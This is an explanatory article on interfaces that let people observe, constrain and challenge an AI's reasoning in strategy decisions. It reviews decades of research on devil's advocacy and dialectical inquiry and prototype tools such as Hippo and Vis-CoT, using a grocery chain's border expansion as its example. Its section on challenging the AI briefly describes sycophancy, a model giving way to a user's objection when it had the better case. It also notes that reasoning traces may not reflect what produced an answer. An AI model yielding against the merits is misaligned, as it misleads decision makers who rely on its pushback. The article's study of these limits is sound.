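# Interfaces for observing, steering and challenging an AI's reasoning in strategy work

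## What is a dialectical interface, and why use one for strategy?

A dialectical interface is a tool in which a person and an AI can each see, question and revise the other's reasoning before they settle on a conclusion. The name comes from dialectic, the old practice of working through a question by objection and reply. Strategy work is one of the harder uses designers have in mind. It means choosing a course of action for an organisation, such as entering a market or buying a competitor, when outcomes are uncertain, feedback is slow and goals conflict. Most of the tools are research prototypes from 2025 and 2026.

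Managers have built disagreement into planning since long before AI. In devil's advocacy, an appointed critic attacks a plan without offering another. In dialectical inquiry, a group debates the plan against a counter-plan built on opposite assumptions. Language models add another party, whose intermediate reasoning appears as text that people can read and, with some tools, change.

### Reasoning models, traces and loops

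A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate steps before its answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that looks dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without reasoning immediately answers "sugar cube" and then forces each line of the riddle to fit that answer. A reasoning model works through the lines one by one, tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, notes that height and drowning have little to do with pencils or candles, and answers "coffee bean". The extra steps use more computing power and can become irrelevant or repetitive.

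The intermediate text is called the reasoning trace. *ReTrace* (2025), which presents a tool for visualising traces, treats the trace as an output separate from the answer that follows. Traces on hard problems can be long and tangled, and *ReasoningFlow* (2025) describes traces that contain planning, reflection, verification and backtracking. A trace therefore contains material that is missing from the answer, as with the pencil and the candle.

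However, the "reasoning" a user sees may be only a summary. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) reports that OpenAI's hosted interface shows summaries and hides the reasoning text, while the interfaces for Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3 return the text. The term "reasoning trace" covers both. Even the full text can leave out things that influenced the answer. A trace's faithfulness is how far it reflects what produced the answer, and nobody can judge that from how sensible the trace looks.

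A reasoning loop is a repeated cycle in which an AI proposes, checks and revises, with or without a person stepping in. Backtracking inside a single trace is a small loop without a person. *Co-CoT* (2025) describes one of the simplest loops that include a person. The model writes numbered steps, then prompts the user for edits before giving a final answer. The user can ask for a different assumption in step 2, remove step 1, or tell the model to proceed. The model rewrites the affected steps and continues. Longer loops use AI agents, which pursue a goal using tools such as a web browser, with little human oversight.

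### A decision with no answer key

A hypothetical regional grocery chain runs 120 supermarkets, a few dozen of them near a national border, and its board must decide whether to open stores in the neighbouring country. The chain could lease ten sites and run them itself, buy a small local competitor, find a franchise partner, or stay out and refurbish its existing stores. The head of strategy has six weeks to prepare a recommendation, with help from a reasoning model.

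*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the 2026 introduction to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, defines strategy as a process in which decision makers select actions designed to bring about a desired future. Every such choice rests on beliefs about cause and effect, many of them tacit. The chain's managers may never have stated their assumption that suppliers will deliver across the border at today's prices. They could even more easily miss the assumption that all sales at the new stores will be additional. Shoppers from the neighbouring country already drive to the chain's border stores, which suggests demand, but if the chain opens near their homes, some of their spending will simply move from the border stores to the new ones.

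The board will find out late, if at all, whether these beliefs are wrong. The new stores might need three or four years to show a reliable profit or loss, and by then the exchange rate and the competition will have changed. If the board decides not to open the ten stores, it will never find out what they would have earned. In a debate in the same journal issue, also titled *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), the strategy scholar Felipe Csaszar says that a chess program gets an unambiguous signal, a win or a loss, whereas strategy has remained largely "nonverifiable". Mari Sako, another contributor, attributes the difficulty to the missing link between action and outcome, because what works depends on context and there may be too many relevant contexts to list.

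Past decisions are of limited use for testing a model's foresight, because the model may have seen the outcomes in its training data, so a good "prediction" could be recall. Business simulations avoid that problem, but *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) objects that they test performance against known payoffs rather than foresight about outcomes that nobody yet knows.

People may also disagree about the goals. Suppose the family that owns most of the chain wants steady dividends, the chief executive wants growth, and the managers of the home stores want the refurbishment money. Market data can't show how much dividend each of them would give up for a point of market share.

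This affects how much of the decision the grocery chain could hand over to AI. The special issue's introduction predicts that organisations will give AI more discretion where someone can score its decisions repeatedly, limit or reverse the damage from errors, state what a good result is, and answer for what happens. Adjusting prices in response to competitors meets these conditions fairly well, while entering a new country meets them poorly. Bengio and colleagues report that reasoning models have made significant progress in mathematics, logic puzzles and structured scientific questions, where someone can verify each step. In the grocery chain's case, a person has to do much of the checking, so the practical question is what that person has access to.

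### What a chat window leaves out of reach

In an ordinary chat window, the head of strategy types the question and gets back 1,500 fluent words that recommend leasing the ten sites in two phases. The supplier-price assumption is built into a margin figure in the ninth paragraph. The answer presents the foreign shoppers as a sign of demand and leaves out the franchise option. Nothing on the screen marks any of these as a choice the AI could have made differently.

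The sociologist James Evans, writing in Chatterji and colleagues, thinks this form of delivery is itself harmful. He says commercial systems generate diverse perspectives internally, then select a "best" answer and present it as a polished recommendation, so a management team never sees the disagreement it could have used. Csaszar, who is far more optimistic about AI in strategy, also warns that fluent output can cause overconfidence.

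Reading the trace helps somewhat. In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe traces as verbose and unstructured, and point out that a user who spots a wrong assumption cannot correct it in place. The user must write a new prompt, read the new answer and trace, and try again. Long conversations make corrections harder because, as Conklin and North observe, the prompts, assumptions and evidence end up scattered and are hard to revise together. For example, the head of strategy may correct the supplier prices on Tuesday but still be working from a summary of margins calculated on Monday with the old prices.

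Putting a "human in the loop" is not enough to solve this. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase to mean that people review and approve a system's actions before it carries them out, so an "approve" button under the 1,500 words would meet their definition.

### Observing, constraining and challenging

There are three things a person can do to a reasoning loop: observe it, constrain it and challenge it.

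Observing means following the reasoning without changing it. The head of strategy would look for where the model brings the foreign shoppers into its argument, and might notice that it considered a franchise partner and dropped the idea after one line. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, also in Chatterji and colleagues, gives the main reason for doing this, which is that people have no grounds to expect a model's strategy to match their goals unless they stay engaged enough to understand the assumptions it makes at each step.

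To constrain is to set the limits within which the model reasons. A person can fix an assumption (suppliers will charge 6% more across the border), rule out an option (no acquisition, because the board will not borrow for one) or set a criterion (the stores must pay back their cost within five years, and no home store closes to fund them). Contested values enter the loop mostly through these constraints. Only the owners can decide that five years is the right payback period, though a model can work out what it implies. The special issue's introduction predicts that the human role in strategy will increasingly be to specify objectives and constraints and to be accountable for the outcome.

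A constraint can fail without anyone noticing. Editing the text on screen affects the next round only if the tool sends the edited material back as context and the model complies with it. Conklin and North add that the content of a deleted passage may remain elsewhere in different words. If the head of strategy deletes the old supplier prices, a profit forecast that the model derived from them may still be in a later summary and affect the next answer.

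Challenging a step in the AI's reasoning means objecting to it, demanding evidence for it or proposing a rival view. Unlike a constraint, a challenge leaves the outcome open. "Assume that half the foreign sales come out of our own border stores" is a constraint, and the model should adopt it. "How do you know those sales would be new?" is a challenge, and the model may have a good answer.

Strategic advice from language models particularly needs to be challenged. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) presented ChatGPT, Claude and other models with seven common business tensions. The models mostly favoured differentiation over commoditisation, augmentation over automation and the long term over the short term, whatever the company's situation. The study ran thousands of simulations, according to NYU Stern, where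 Levina teaches. The head of strategy could use the same method by describing the chain once as a discounter and once as an upmarket grocer. If the recommendation doesn't change, it probably depends little on the facts about the chain.

By definition, a dialectical interface must also let the AI challenge the person. If the head of strategy believes that shoppers across the border know the brand, the model should be able to ask for the survey behind that belief. For that, a tool needs some record of who asserted what. Conklin and North propose an "assumption ledger" that keeps a person's commitments apart from assumptions the model inferred. A read-only trace viewer allows only observation, and a form with a budget limit allows only constraint, so neither is dialectical in this sense, though both may be useful. There is also little dialectic if the model gives way to every objection. Sycophancy,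 a model's tendency to agree with its user regardless of the merits, can make a challenge look successful when the model had the better case.

### Relying on the answer

Whatever the tool allows, the person eventually accepts or rejects the AI's output. Deference means adopting that output with little or no checking, whether it is right or wrong. A chief executive who reads "lease ten sites" and puts it into the board papers the same afternoon is deferring, even if ten sites proves an excellent choice.

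Overreliance means accepting wrong output, and it can happen even when people check some of that output. Suppose a model estimates the cost of new stores using the country's average retail rent, but the proposed sites are in two expensive border towns. If the finance team copies the figure into the budget, it has overrelied on the model, even if it checked the arithmetic carefully.

Appropriate reliance means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The chain's team would be relying on the model appropriately if they kept its customs timetable, which the lawyers confirmed, but rejected its demand forecast after loyalty-card records showed that most of the foreign shoppers live ten minutes from the proposed sites.

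Rejecting good advice is therefore also a failure, and possibly an expensive one. *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026) gives reason to doubt that human intervention always helps. Supermarkets differ from technology start-ups, but a manager who overrides a better forecaster still makes the plan worse. This is why Conklin and North want studies to count separately how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice.

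These terms are hard to apply to strategy because someone has to know which advice was right. Pang and colleagues note that research on reliance on language models has mostly used questions with objective answers, such as facts or law-school admission test items. In the grocery case, questions about the rent figure and the customs timetable have objective answers, but "Should we enter?" does not and may never have one. Experiments can therefore measure appropriate reliance more easily for parts of a strategic decision than for the decision as a whole.

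People do let errors through, at least on simpler tasks. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. The effect of effort supports tools that let users fix a step where they find it, though the effect of attitudes suggests that easier editing will not be enough for everyone.

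### Two claims to test

The argument for dialectical interfaces is that they improve decisions. A person who can see, limit and dispute the reasoning should catch errors hidden in a finished answer, and should be able to add what the model lacks, such as the loyalty-card records. The argument against them is that they may instead make users more confident in conclusions they have not really checked. Reading a trace, deleting a step and typing an objection all feel like scrutiny, but a user can do these things for an hour without correcting the border-store mistake.

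Higher confidence is consistent with both claims, so some early results are hard to interpret. In 2025, Pang and colleagues tested a prototype that used GPT-4o to arrange a trace as an editable tree. The 16 participants worked on decisions with uncertain trade-offs, and reported more control, more awareness of assumptions and more confidence in the final decision than with a plainer editable interface. Their confidence may have been justified, but decisions of that kind have no right answer to check it against.

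Evans summarises experiments reported by Chatterji and colleagues, but doesn't give sample sizes or model names. People who received a single credible recommendation felt confident but were poor at telling true from false new information. People did better, but felt less confident, when the AI argued openly for or against their starting view. If that pattern holds for strategy work, users might feel less comfortable with a good interface than with a bad one, and satisfaction surveys would mislead designers.

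To tell the two claims apart, experimenters need tasks where they know which advice is wrong. Conklin and North plan to test their workspace this way against ordinary chat and against chat that shows the raw reasoning, using matched conversations that contain both correct and incorrect advice. They also plan to compare it with a simpler editable tool, and they accept in advance that a negligible benefit in an adequately large study would count against their design, even if users preferred it.

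## Does organised opposition improve strategic judgement?

Management researchers began trying out organised disagreement in the late 1960s, with people playing every role. In *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969), Richard Mason argued that a good planning technique should expose the assumptions behind a plan so that managers can reconsider them, and should suggest more relevant ones. He thought existing techniques often failed to do this.

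*An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies* (Simko, 1992) describes how Mason tried his own approach at RMK Abrasives. Two groups of top executives there held almost opposite views of how the company worked, and they had no time to test their assumptions before the deadline. Mason presented both plans himself, using the same operating data for each, and showed that every figure, including profit and return on investment, could support either plan. The executives had mistaken a disagreement about assumptions for one about data. After watching the debate, they wrote a new plan.

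Ian Mitroff and several colleagues turned this into a repeatable method. *Assumptional Analysis* (Mitroff, Emshoff and Kilmann, 1979) sets out a procedure for uncovering assumptions, working out their effects and challenging them. *On Strategic Assumption-Making* (Mitroff and Emshoff, 1979) proposes such methods for ill-structured problems, where the right solution depends on how people define the problem. If a company is losing market share because its sales force is unhappy, for instance, a reorganisation will do little good. Mitroff and Emshoff wanted the debate to show each side that the other found its "givens" quite unnatural, rather than to produce a winner.

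### How the two procedures work

Suppose the grocery chain's head of strategy recommends leasing ten sites across the border. In devil's advocacy, the board gives the plan and its figures to the finance director and asks her to find everything wrong with it. She points out that the rent estimate uses a national average although the sites are in expensive towns, that no supplier has confirmed a price, and that the sales forecast includes people who already shop at the chain's border stores. She doesn't propose an alternative. The head of strategy revises the plan, she criticises the new version, and they continue until the board accepts the plan or drops it. If the board drops the plan, it will have studied the ten sites closely without learning anything about the franchise option.

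Dialectical inquiry takes more work. Simko describes a four-step version that Emshoff and Mitroff published in 1978, which the chain could apply like this:

1. **Specify the assumptions.** The team works backwards from the plan to what must be true for it to succeed. Foreign shoppers must spend more once they have a store nearby, suppliers must deliver at today's prices, and local competitors must not start a price war.
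2. **Negate them and debate.** A second team assumes the opposite and asks what the chain should do in that case, using the same data. It proposes extending the border stores and opening nothing abroad. The two teams then argue in front of the board. The first team takes the loyalty-card records as proof that people near the proposed sites know the brand, and the second as proof that the chain already has their money.
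3. **Pool the assumptions.** The board collects the assumptions from both plans, rates each one for importance and certainty, and decides which it can accept.
4. **Write a new plan.** The board might lease two sites an hour further from the border, where few people visit the existing stores, and find out there what suppliers really charge.

The counter-plan gives the board an alternative if the first plan fails, but it may also make the board feel that it has to pick one of the two. Richard Cosier and Charles Schwenk, who preferred devil's advocacy, argued this in 1980. They thought that a planner who receives only a critique is more likely to go back to the data and form new assumptions than to adopt someone else's.

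### What the early experiments found

Mason and Mitroff worked with real companies and had no comparison groups, so they couldn't tell whether dialectical inquiry led to better plans than a simpler method. In a laboratory study, *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems*, Cosier, Ruble and Aplin (1978) found that dialectical inquiry generally did not produce significantly better objective performance than other approaches.

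Simko describes two experiments that Cosier and colleagues reported that year. In the first, 84 MBA students made predictions from sets of figures, with advice that either agreed or conflicted. The students found conflicting advice more helpful, but their predictions were not significantly more accurate. In the second, 108 business undergraduates ran a small simulated retail business for eight rounds, setting prices, product mix, advertising and promotions. After the second round, some students received an expert's plan alone, some a plan with a critique, some a plan with a counter-plan, and some no help. Students with the critique made more profit than those with the counter-plan or the expert's plan alone in all three markets, and more than those without help in two of the three.

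However, the students with the counter-plan just received two documents and never debated them. Mitroff replied that dialectical inquiry was meant to help people with a stake in a problem invent new options through heated argument, not choose from a fixed list. This is a fair objection to using the experiment to judge whether Mason's method works. But a chatbot can also produce a plan and a counter-plan that nobody debates, and Cosier's evidence suggests that its user would do better to ask for a critique.

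*Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (1984) reports another laboratory experiment, which resembles working in a chat window even more closely. Participants recommended strategies for a company described in a case. Those who read a devil's advocate's critique came up with more strategic alternatives than those who read a counter-plan or only an expert's report. The critique also weakened the expert report's influence on their final recommendations, while the counter-plan did not. However, people who read the critique generated fewer alternatives for individual business functions than people who had no help.

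Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, found signs that the order in which participants saw the material could affect the results of the prediction tasks used in many comparisons of these methods.

Later researchers mostly studied groups. In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan gave a business case to groups of MBA students, who used dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus (discussing until everyone agrees). According to Simko, judges who taught or researched management rated the recommendations and assumptions from the two conflict methods, dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, above those from consensus. Dialectical inquiry was better than devil's advocacy at bringing out assumptions. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger,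 Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) compared the three methods among fast-advancing middle managers. Both conflict methods again produced better decisions than consensus, but the researchers found no difference between the two.

Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory results found devil's advocacy more effective than relying on one expert's plan. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk found that groups using devil's advocacy considered more alternatives and chose better ones than groups using dialectical inquiry. In *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* (2005), online groups that used dialectical inquiry made no better decisions than groups that used consensus, although they believed they had evaluated the problem more deeply.

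So an organised attack on a plan probably helps, but a full counter-plan doesn't reliably help more. That conclusion depends heavily on judges' ratings of written cases, where nobody finds out how the strategy would have turned out. *The Boundaries Extended* (Chanin and Simko, 1991) instead used a computerised business game, with 16 groups of four students and eight groups of four managers. Groups using dialectical inquiry spent more on plant and on research and development than the others. Chanin and Simko regarded this as better long-term positioning, but higher spending is only better if it pays off, and they had just two groups of managers for each method. In Simko's later business-game experiments with undergraduates, MBA students and managers, dialectical inquiry outperformed consensus.

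### The price in acceptance

People also have to carry out a strategy, so it matters whether they accept it. In the 1986 experiment, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to keep working together. In the 1989 study, middle managers who used either conflict method also accepted their groups' decisions less, though they reported re-examining their own assumptions more. The online groups showed the same pattern.

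This could harm the grocery chain. If the board chooses the two-site plan after a bitter debate, the managers who argued for ten sites will have to open the two, and the home-store managers will have to give up part of their refurbishment money.

The drawbacks of organised opposition may lessen with practice. Schweiger and colleagues found that experience with the methods improved the quality and speed of decisions, as well as members' reactions. Chanin and Simko reported that participants were more satisfied with the conflict methods than with consensus, and found the structured debate exhilarating. Perhaps arguing is more enjoyable in a game with visible results than over a written case.

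Simko also tested a variant called dialectical exchange, in which two subgroups each write a plan, then swap and argue for the other's. The head of strategy would have to make the best case for staying at home, which is harder to do while dismissing the idea. Dialectical exchange performed about as well as dialectical inquiry, with significantly less perceived conflict.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

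In all these procedures, someone objects because it is their job. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth suspected that this makes the objections less effective, and began an experiment in 1998 to test the idea, which Nemeth describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants sat at computers in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. They all favoured a low sum. The messages they saw from the others were scripted, and sometimes one member argued for a high sum. The arguments were the same either way, but some participants believed they were the member's real opinion, while others knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

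Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had considered both sides fairly evenly, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts in favour of their original position, as if they had used the exercise to convince themselves they were right. Critics of dialectical interfaces worry about this kind of false reassurance, which occurred here without any AI.

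Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured solutions to a management problem. An accomplice typed the same scripted objections in every group, either as a sincere dissenter or as a devil's advocate appointed by the experimenter. The devil's advocate either hid their real opinion, openly disagreed with the assigned position or openly agreed with it. Sincere dissent led participants to produce more solutions, and more creative ones, than any of the three devil's advocate versions, including the one in which the advocate agreed with the objections. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part, partly because nobody can persuade a role-player to change position.

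Experiments have also found benefits from real disagreement. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and a member who preferred a different option reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. In *Dissent and Group Decision Quality* (2006), 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. Groups whose members started with different preferences decided better, even when none of them preferred the right candidate at first.

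Assigned dissent may still be useful as an addition to genuine disagreement. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied groups' tendency to keep putting money into a losing course of action. Devil's advocacy reduced this tendency in groups whose members already disagreed. The chain's board could therefore ask who already doubts the plan before it appoints a critic, since someone such as the manager of a border store may have doubted it for months.

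### AI as the assigned critic

An AI that objects on instruction is also an assigned critic, and its users know it was told to object. Nemeth's results suggest that it might make them more committed to the plan it attacks, although the experiments tested only dissent that participants believed came from people. An AI critic has one advantage over the finance director, because it has no colleagues to offend or career to protect.

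In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o as a devil's advocate in 12 online groups of four Korean participants. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors believed they could decide whether the junior received a bonus. The groups chose an employee to promote and a contract partner, once with the AI and once without it. The AI questioned the majority's view about every eight messages.

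With the AI present, average satisfaction with the decision process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89. Psychological safety, or how safe people feel speaking up, did not change significantly. One junior said the AI made them feel less alone in disagreeing, while a senior found it a useful trigger at first but increasingly ignored it. The tasks had no right answers, so the study can't show whether the decisions improved.

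The same team tried to support sincere dissent in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 96 people in 24 groups. In one condition, the AI again wrote its own counterarguments. In the other, the junior member could also privately send the AI an objection, which it paraphrased and posted as its own. The researchers expected this to make juniors feel safer. Juniors participated more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. When the AI posted only its own counterarguments, the atmosphere became more flexible and satisfaction rose. Perhaps juniors felt worse when the AI relayed their objections because they had to watch seniors dismiss them as just another AI remark.

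Researchers often measure decision quality with a "hidden profile" task, in which each member of a group has some facts the others lack, and the group can identify the best option only by combining them. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave such a task to 138 groups of three, who had to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. GPT-5 followed the chat in two of the three conditions. It could summarise the discussion, prompt quiet members, or act as devil's advocate by raising an alternative when the group seemed to agree too soon. It did not have the correct answer.

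Only 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose correctly without the AI, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) with it, both when it wrote to the whole group and when it messaged each member privately. The improvement is large, but we can't tell how much of it came from the devil's advocacy, because the AI combined this with summaries and prompts. Córdova and colleagues also counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and the groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may therefore have come from members going along with a correct majority.

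A larger experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), assigned 1,475 people to 281 groups that each chose a city for a sporting event, also with a hidden profile. A GPT-4o facilitator got groups to share more information, mainly by drawing in the least engaged members, but neither it nor human facilitators had a significant effect on the final choice. The two experiments used different models, tasks and kinds of intervention, and any of these differences could explain why only one found better decisions.

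In both experiments, the groups already held all the facts they needed. But perhaps nobody in the grocery chain's boardroom knows how a local competitor will respond to ten new stores. An AI critic can ask about this, but someone still has to find out.

### Can an AI supply a real alternative?

Dialectical inquiry requires a counter-plan that really differs from the plan, whereas a devil's advocate only has to find faults. The "trendslop" experiment by Romasanta and colleagues gives reason to doubt that a model will come up with such a counter-plan by itself. According to *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026), seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, usually favoured the same one of two options across 15,000 simulations. Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons often made little difference. ChatGPT sometimes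 recommended both options instead of choosing.

This weakens the case for simply consulting several models. If the board asks three companies' models about the border plan and all three suggest a phased launch, it may mistake their answers for three independent opinions. The researchers trace the shared preferences to training data, in which words such as "augmentation" have positive associations and "commoditization" has negative ones. Models trained on similar text are likely to have similar preferences, so their agreement adds little evidence that a phased launch is the right choice.

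However, the experiment measured which option models prefer, and a person can assign a model a position it would not have picked. The researchers think that models can help to generate alternatives and find blind spots, and that users who know a model's leanings can get more insight by challenging them. Córdova and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that an assigned role can work, since their AI raised alternatives without knowing the right answer and the groups with AI did better. But those alternatives came from a list of three candidates, and a strategy team may need an option that nobody has listed.

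Mitroff's second step suggests a more demanding prompt than "give me another view". The head of strategy can write down the assumption that sales at the new stores will be additional, tell the model it is false, and ask for the best plan. Different models could each receive a different false assumption, which should produce more varied answers than asking them all the same question. The head of strategy should then check whether the counter-plan would spend money on different things. If it still leases the ten sites, but more slowly and with a loyalty app added, the model has only reworded the original plan.

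*Shaping The Tool Or Shaping The Mind* (Liu, Manson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a study comparing three AI assistants for strategic decisions with one another and with a control condition. One assistant criticises the user's initial ideas, a dialectical one offers alternatives and combines them into a resolution, and the third only supplies information. A second study trains the users instead of changing the tool. The researchers plan to measure how thoroughly people work through the information and how much mental effort they use. The dialectical assistant writes the synthesis itself, whereas Mason presented the two sides at RMK Abrasives and left the synthesis to the executives.

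## How can a person see and edit an AI's reasoning?

To object to a step in an AI's reasoning, a person first has to find it, which is slow in a long trace. Some tools only make the trace easier to read. For example, the tool in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) replaces the plain text with a line of steps and shows how an error in one step spreads to later ones. Other tools, such as Hippo, which Pang and colleagues built in 2025, also let the user edit the reasoning and get a new answer based on the edits.

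### From a trace to a tree

Hippo uses two language models. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that returns its full reasoning text, writes the trace and the answer, while GPT-4o organises the trace for the user. Pang and colleagues explain the process with the question "Where should I travel to during the spring break?":

1. Hippo sends the question to R1 and collects the trace, which moves between beaches, cruises, budgets and types of traveller.
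2. GPT-4o sorts the trace into a tree. It receives the text in chunks, since models do worse with very long inputs, and adds tags to mark topics and branches. "Beach destinations" becomes a node, with Cancún, Miami and some quieter beaches below it.
3. GPT-4o flags nodes where the user's preferences or experience would help, such as one that raises the question of a budget. Hippo pauses there until the user answers or skips the question.
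4. The user edits the tree. They can rewrite a node, delete it along with its branches, regenerate it, or type a prompt to add a new one.
5. Hippo sends R1 the original question followed by the edited reasoning, in the place where R1's own reasoning would normally go. R1 then writes an answer.
6. GPT-4o links the sentences of the answer to related nodes. When the user points at a sentence, Hippo highlights its nodes.

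An early version of Hippo paused at every node, which users found exhausting. They also disliked answering the same question on different branches, so Hippo now drops any question that closely resembles an earlier one.

In the fifth step, R1 continues from the edited text as if it had generated that text, and the nodes that the user didn't edit go back unchanged. If the head of strategy corrects the supplier prices in one node, a later node may still contain a profit margin based on the old prices. Hippo can regenerate the later node, but the user has to notice that it is out of date.

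The links in the sixth step are easy to misread. GPT-4o makes them by comparing meanings, so a link shows only that a node and a sentence are about similar things. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the node caused the sentence. It is also an open question whether the trace reflects what produced the answer at all.

The flags are also limited because they depend on what R1 writes. When a computational neuroscientist tried Hippo on a question about how the brain stores memories, it paused at a line in which R1 had written that it was "a bit fuzzy" about a mechanism. The neuroscientist could see why Hippo had paused there but had nothing to add. GPT-4o had flagged a doubt that R1 had put into words. It is probably less likely to flag an assumption that R1 states without hesitation, and it can't flag one that R1 never states. The grocery chain's most expensive mistake,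 treating all sales at the new stores as additional, could easily go unflagged for either reason.

### What users did with Hippo

Pang and colleagues tested Hippo with 16 people aged 19 to 40, all regular chatbot users. Each participant worked on one personal dilemma with Hippo and another with a simpler interface. In one dilemma, their parents were struggling with money because of cognitive decline but didn't want help. In the other, a close friend kept staying over and eating their food without asking. The simpler interface showed R1's reasoning as ordinary text, which participants could also edit, so the comparison tests the tree and the flagged questions rather than the ability to edit.

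On seven-point scales, participants rated their control over the reasoning at 4.19 on average with the simpler interface and 5.75 with Hippo. They also gave higher ratings with Hippo for their awareness of the assumptions in the reasoning (4.69 versus 6.25) and their confidence in their potential decision (5.06 versus 6.06). The confidence result could be due to chance, because it was one of nine ratings and barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Satisfaction with the answer (5.50 versus 6.06) and caution when reading it (3.56 versus 4.31) did not differ significantly between the interfaces.

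Participants also split on caution, which the average does not show. Seven became more cautious with Hippo, seven became less cautious and two stayed neutral. One of the less cautious participants said they had spent more time on the reasoning and understood the situation better, so they trusted the answer to match their feedback. That trust was reasonable only if the reasoning was sound.

The study did not measure decision quality, and dilemmas like these have no right answer to measure it against. Pang and colleagues warn that users might steer the model with biased feedback and end up more confident in a harmful result.

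The participants all responded to the flagged questions, but they seldom edited the tree unless Hippo asked them to. One saw no reason to change the content because it "made a lot of sense". With the simpler interface, only four people typed in their own experiences or opinions, while the others deleted text or made no edits. One participant said, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start."

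This is a serious problem for any tool that relies on editing, because the errors that most need correcting are the ones that make sense at first reading. Having the model ask more questions might help, but one participant, a movie producer, said that a model that needed to check with them so often didn't seem very good.

The example closest to strategy work came after the study, when a financial analyst asked to use Hippo. The analyst's employer was considering buying another company, and the analyst asked for the case for and against the purchase. When Hippo paused, the analyst supplied facts about the target's market share and technology, which Hippo used in later branches. The analyst said the process resembled corporate boardroom discussions, and that a bare list of pros and cons would only have raised the question of where they came from. This suggests Hippo can help someone prepare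 for a board's questions, but it was a single session and nobody assessed the advice.

Editing might also help the user understand the reasoning. *DesignerlyLoop* (2025) describes a tool that lets designers edit, regenerate or remove pieces of a model's reasoning. One participant said, "The process of deleting AI-generated outputs is also the process of understanding them." If that is right, the head of strategy would benefit from cutting a tree down to the ten nodes that matter, even if the recommendation stayed the same.

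### Cutting a step and everything after it

*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to the old profit margin in the later node. The tool prompts the model to reason in separate steps and draws each step as a node in a graph. Each node's confidence score is the average log-probability of the tokens (words or parts of words) in that step. The score measures how predictable the wording was to the model, so a common misconception in familiar words could score well.

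Vis-CoT gives the user three operations. Flagging a step marks it as wrong but leaves it on the screen. Pruning deletes a step and everything that follows from it. Grafting adds a step the user has written. After a graft, Vis-CoT builds a new prompt from the unflagged steps that lead up to it, followed by the user's step, and asks the model to continue.

In an example from Pather and colleagues, a model was asked how many legs are on a farm after a farmer with 15 cows and 23 chickens sells six cows and buys eight chickens. The model correctly counted 36 cow legs and 62 chicken legs, which makes 98, but then added two for the farmer. The user pruned the step about the farmer, which also removed the final total of 100, so the reasoning ended at 98. This took less than 15 seconds.

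Pruning solves the problem of outdated figures, because the model has to work out the later steps again. But it can also delete good work. In the basic version of Vis-CoT, the graph is a straight line in which each step leads only to the next. If the head of strategy prunes a supplier price in step 4, a customs timetable in step 9 disappears too, even though it has nothing to do with prices.

### Who makes the corrections?

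Pather and colleagues tested Vis-CoT with Llama-2-70B-Chat, a model from 2023, and compared it with an interface that showed the reasoning but only let users accept the answer or start again. They report that Vis-CoT raised accuracy from 74.8% to 91.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 79.5% to 94.1% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. On 100 planning tasks that the team wrote, such as scheduling conferences, accuracy rose from 68% to 92%.

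The study's 24 participants were recruited from a local university and had backgrounds in computer science or related fields. Only some of them used Vis-CoT to correct the model's reasoning. Pather and colleagues don't say whether these participants could see the correct answers. This hardly matters for school maths, because a computer science student can solve the problem and then prune the model's reasoning until it reaches the same answer. The study had no group that solved the problems without AI, so we can't tell how much of the 91.7% came from the participants' own arithmetic.

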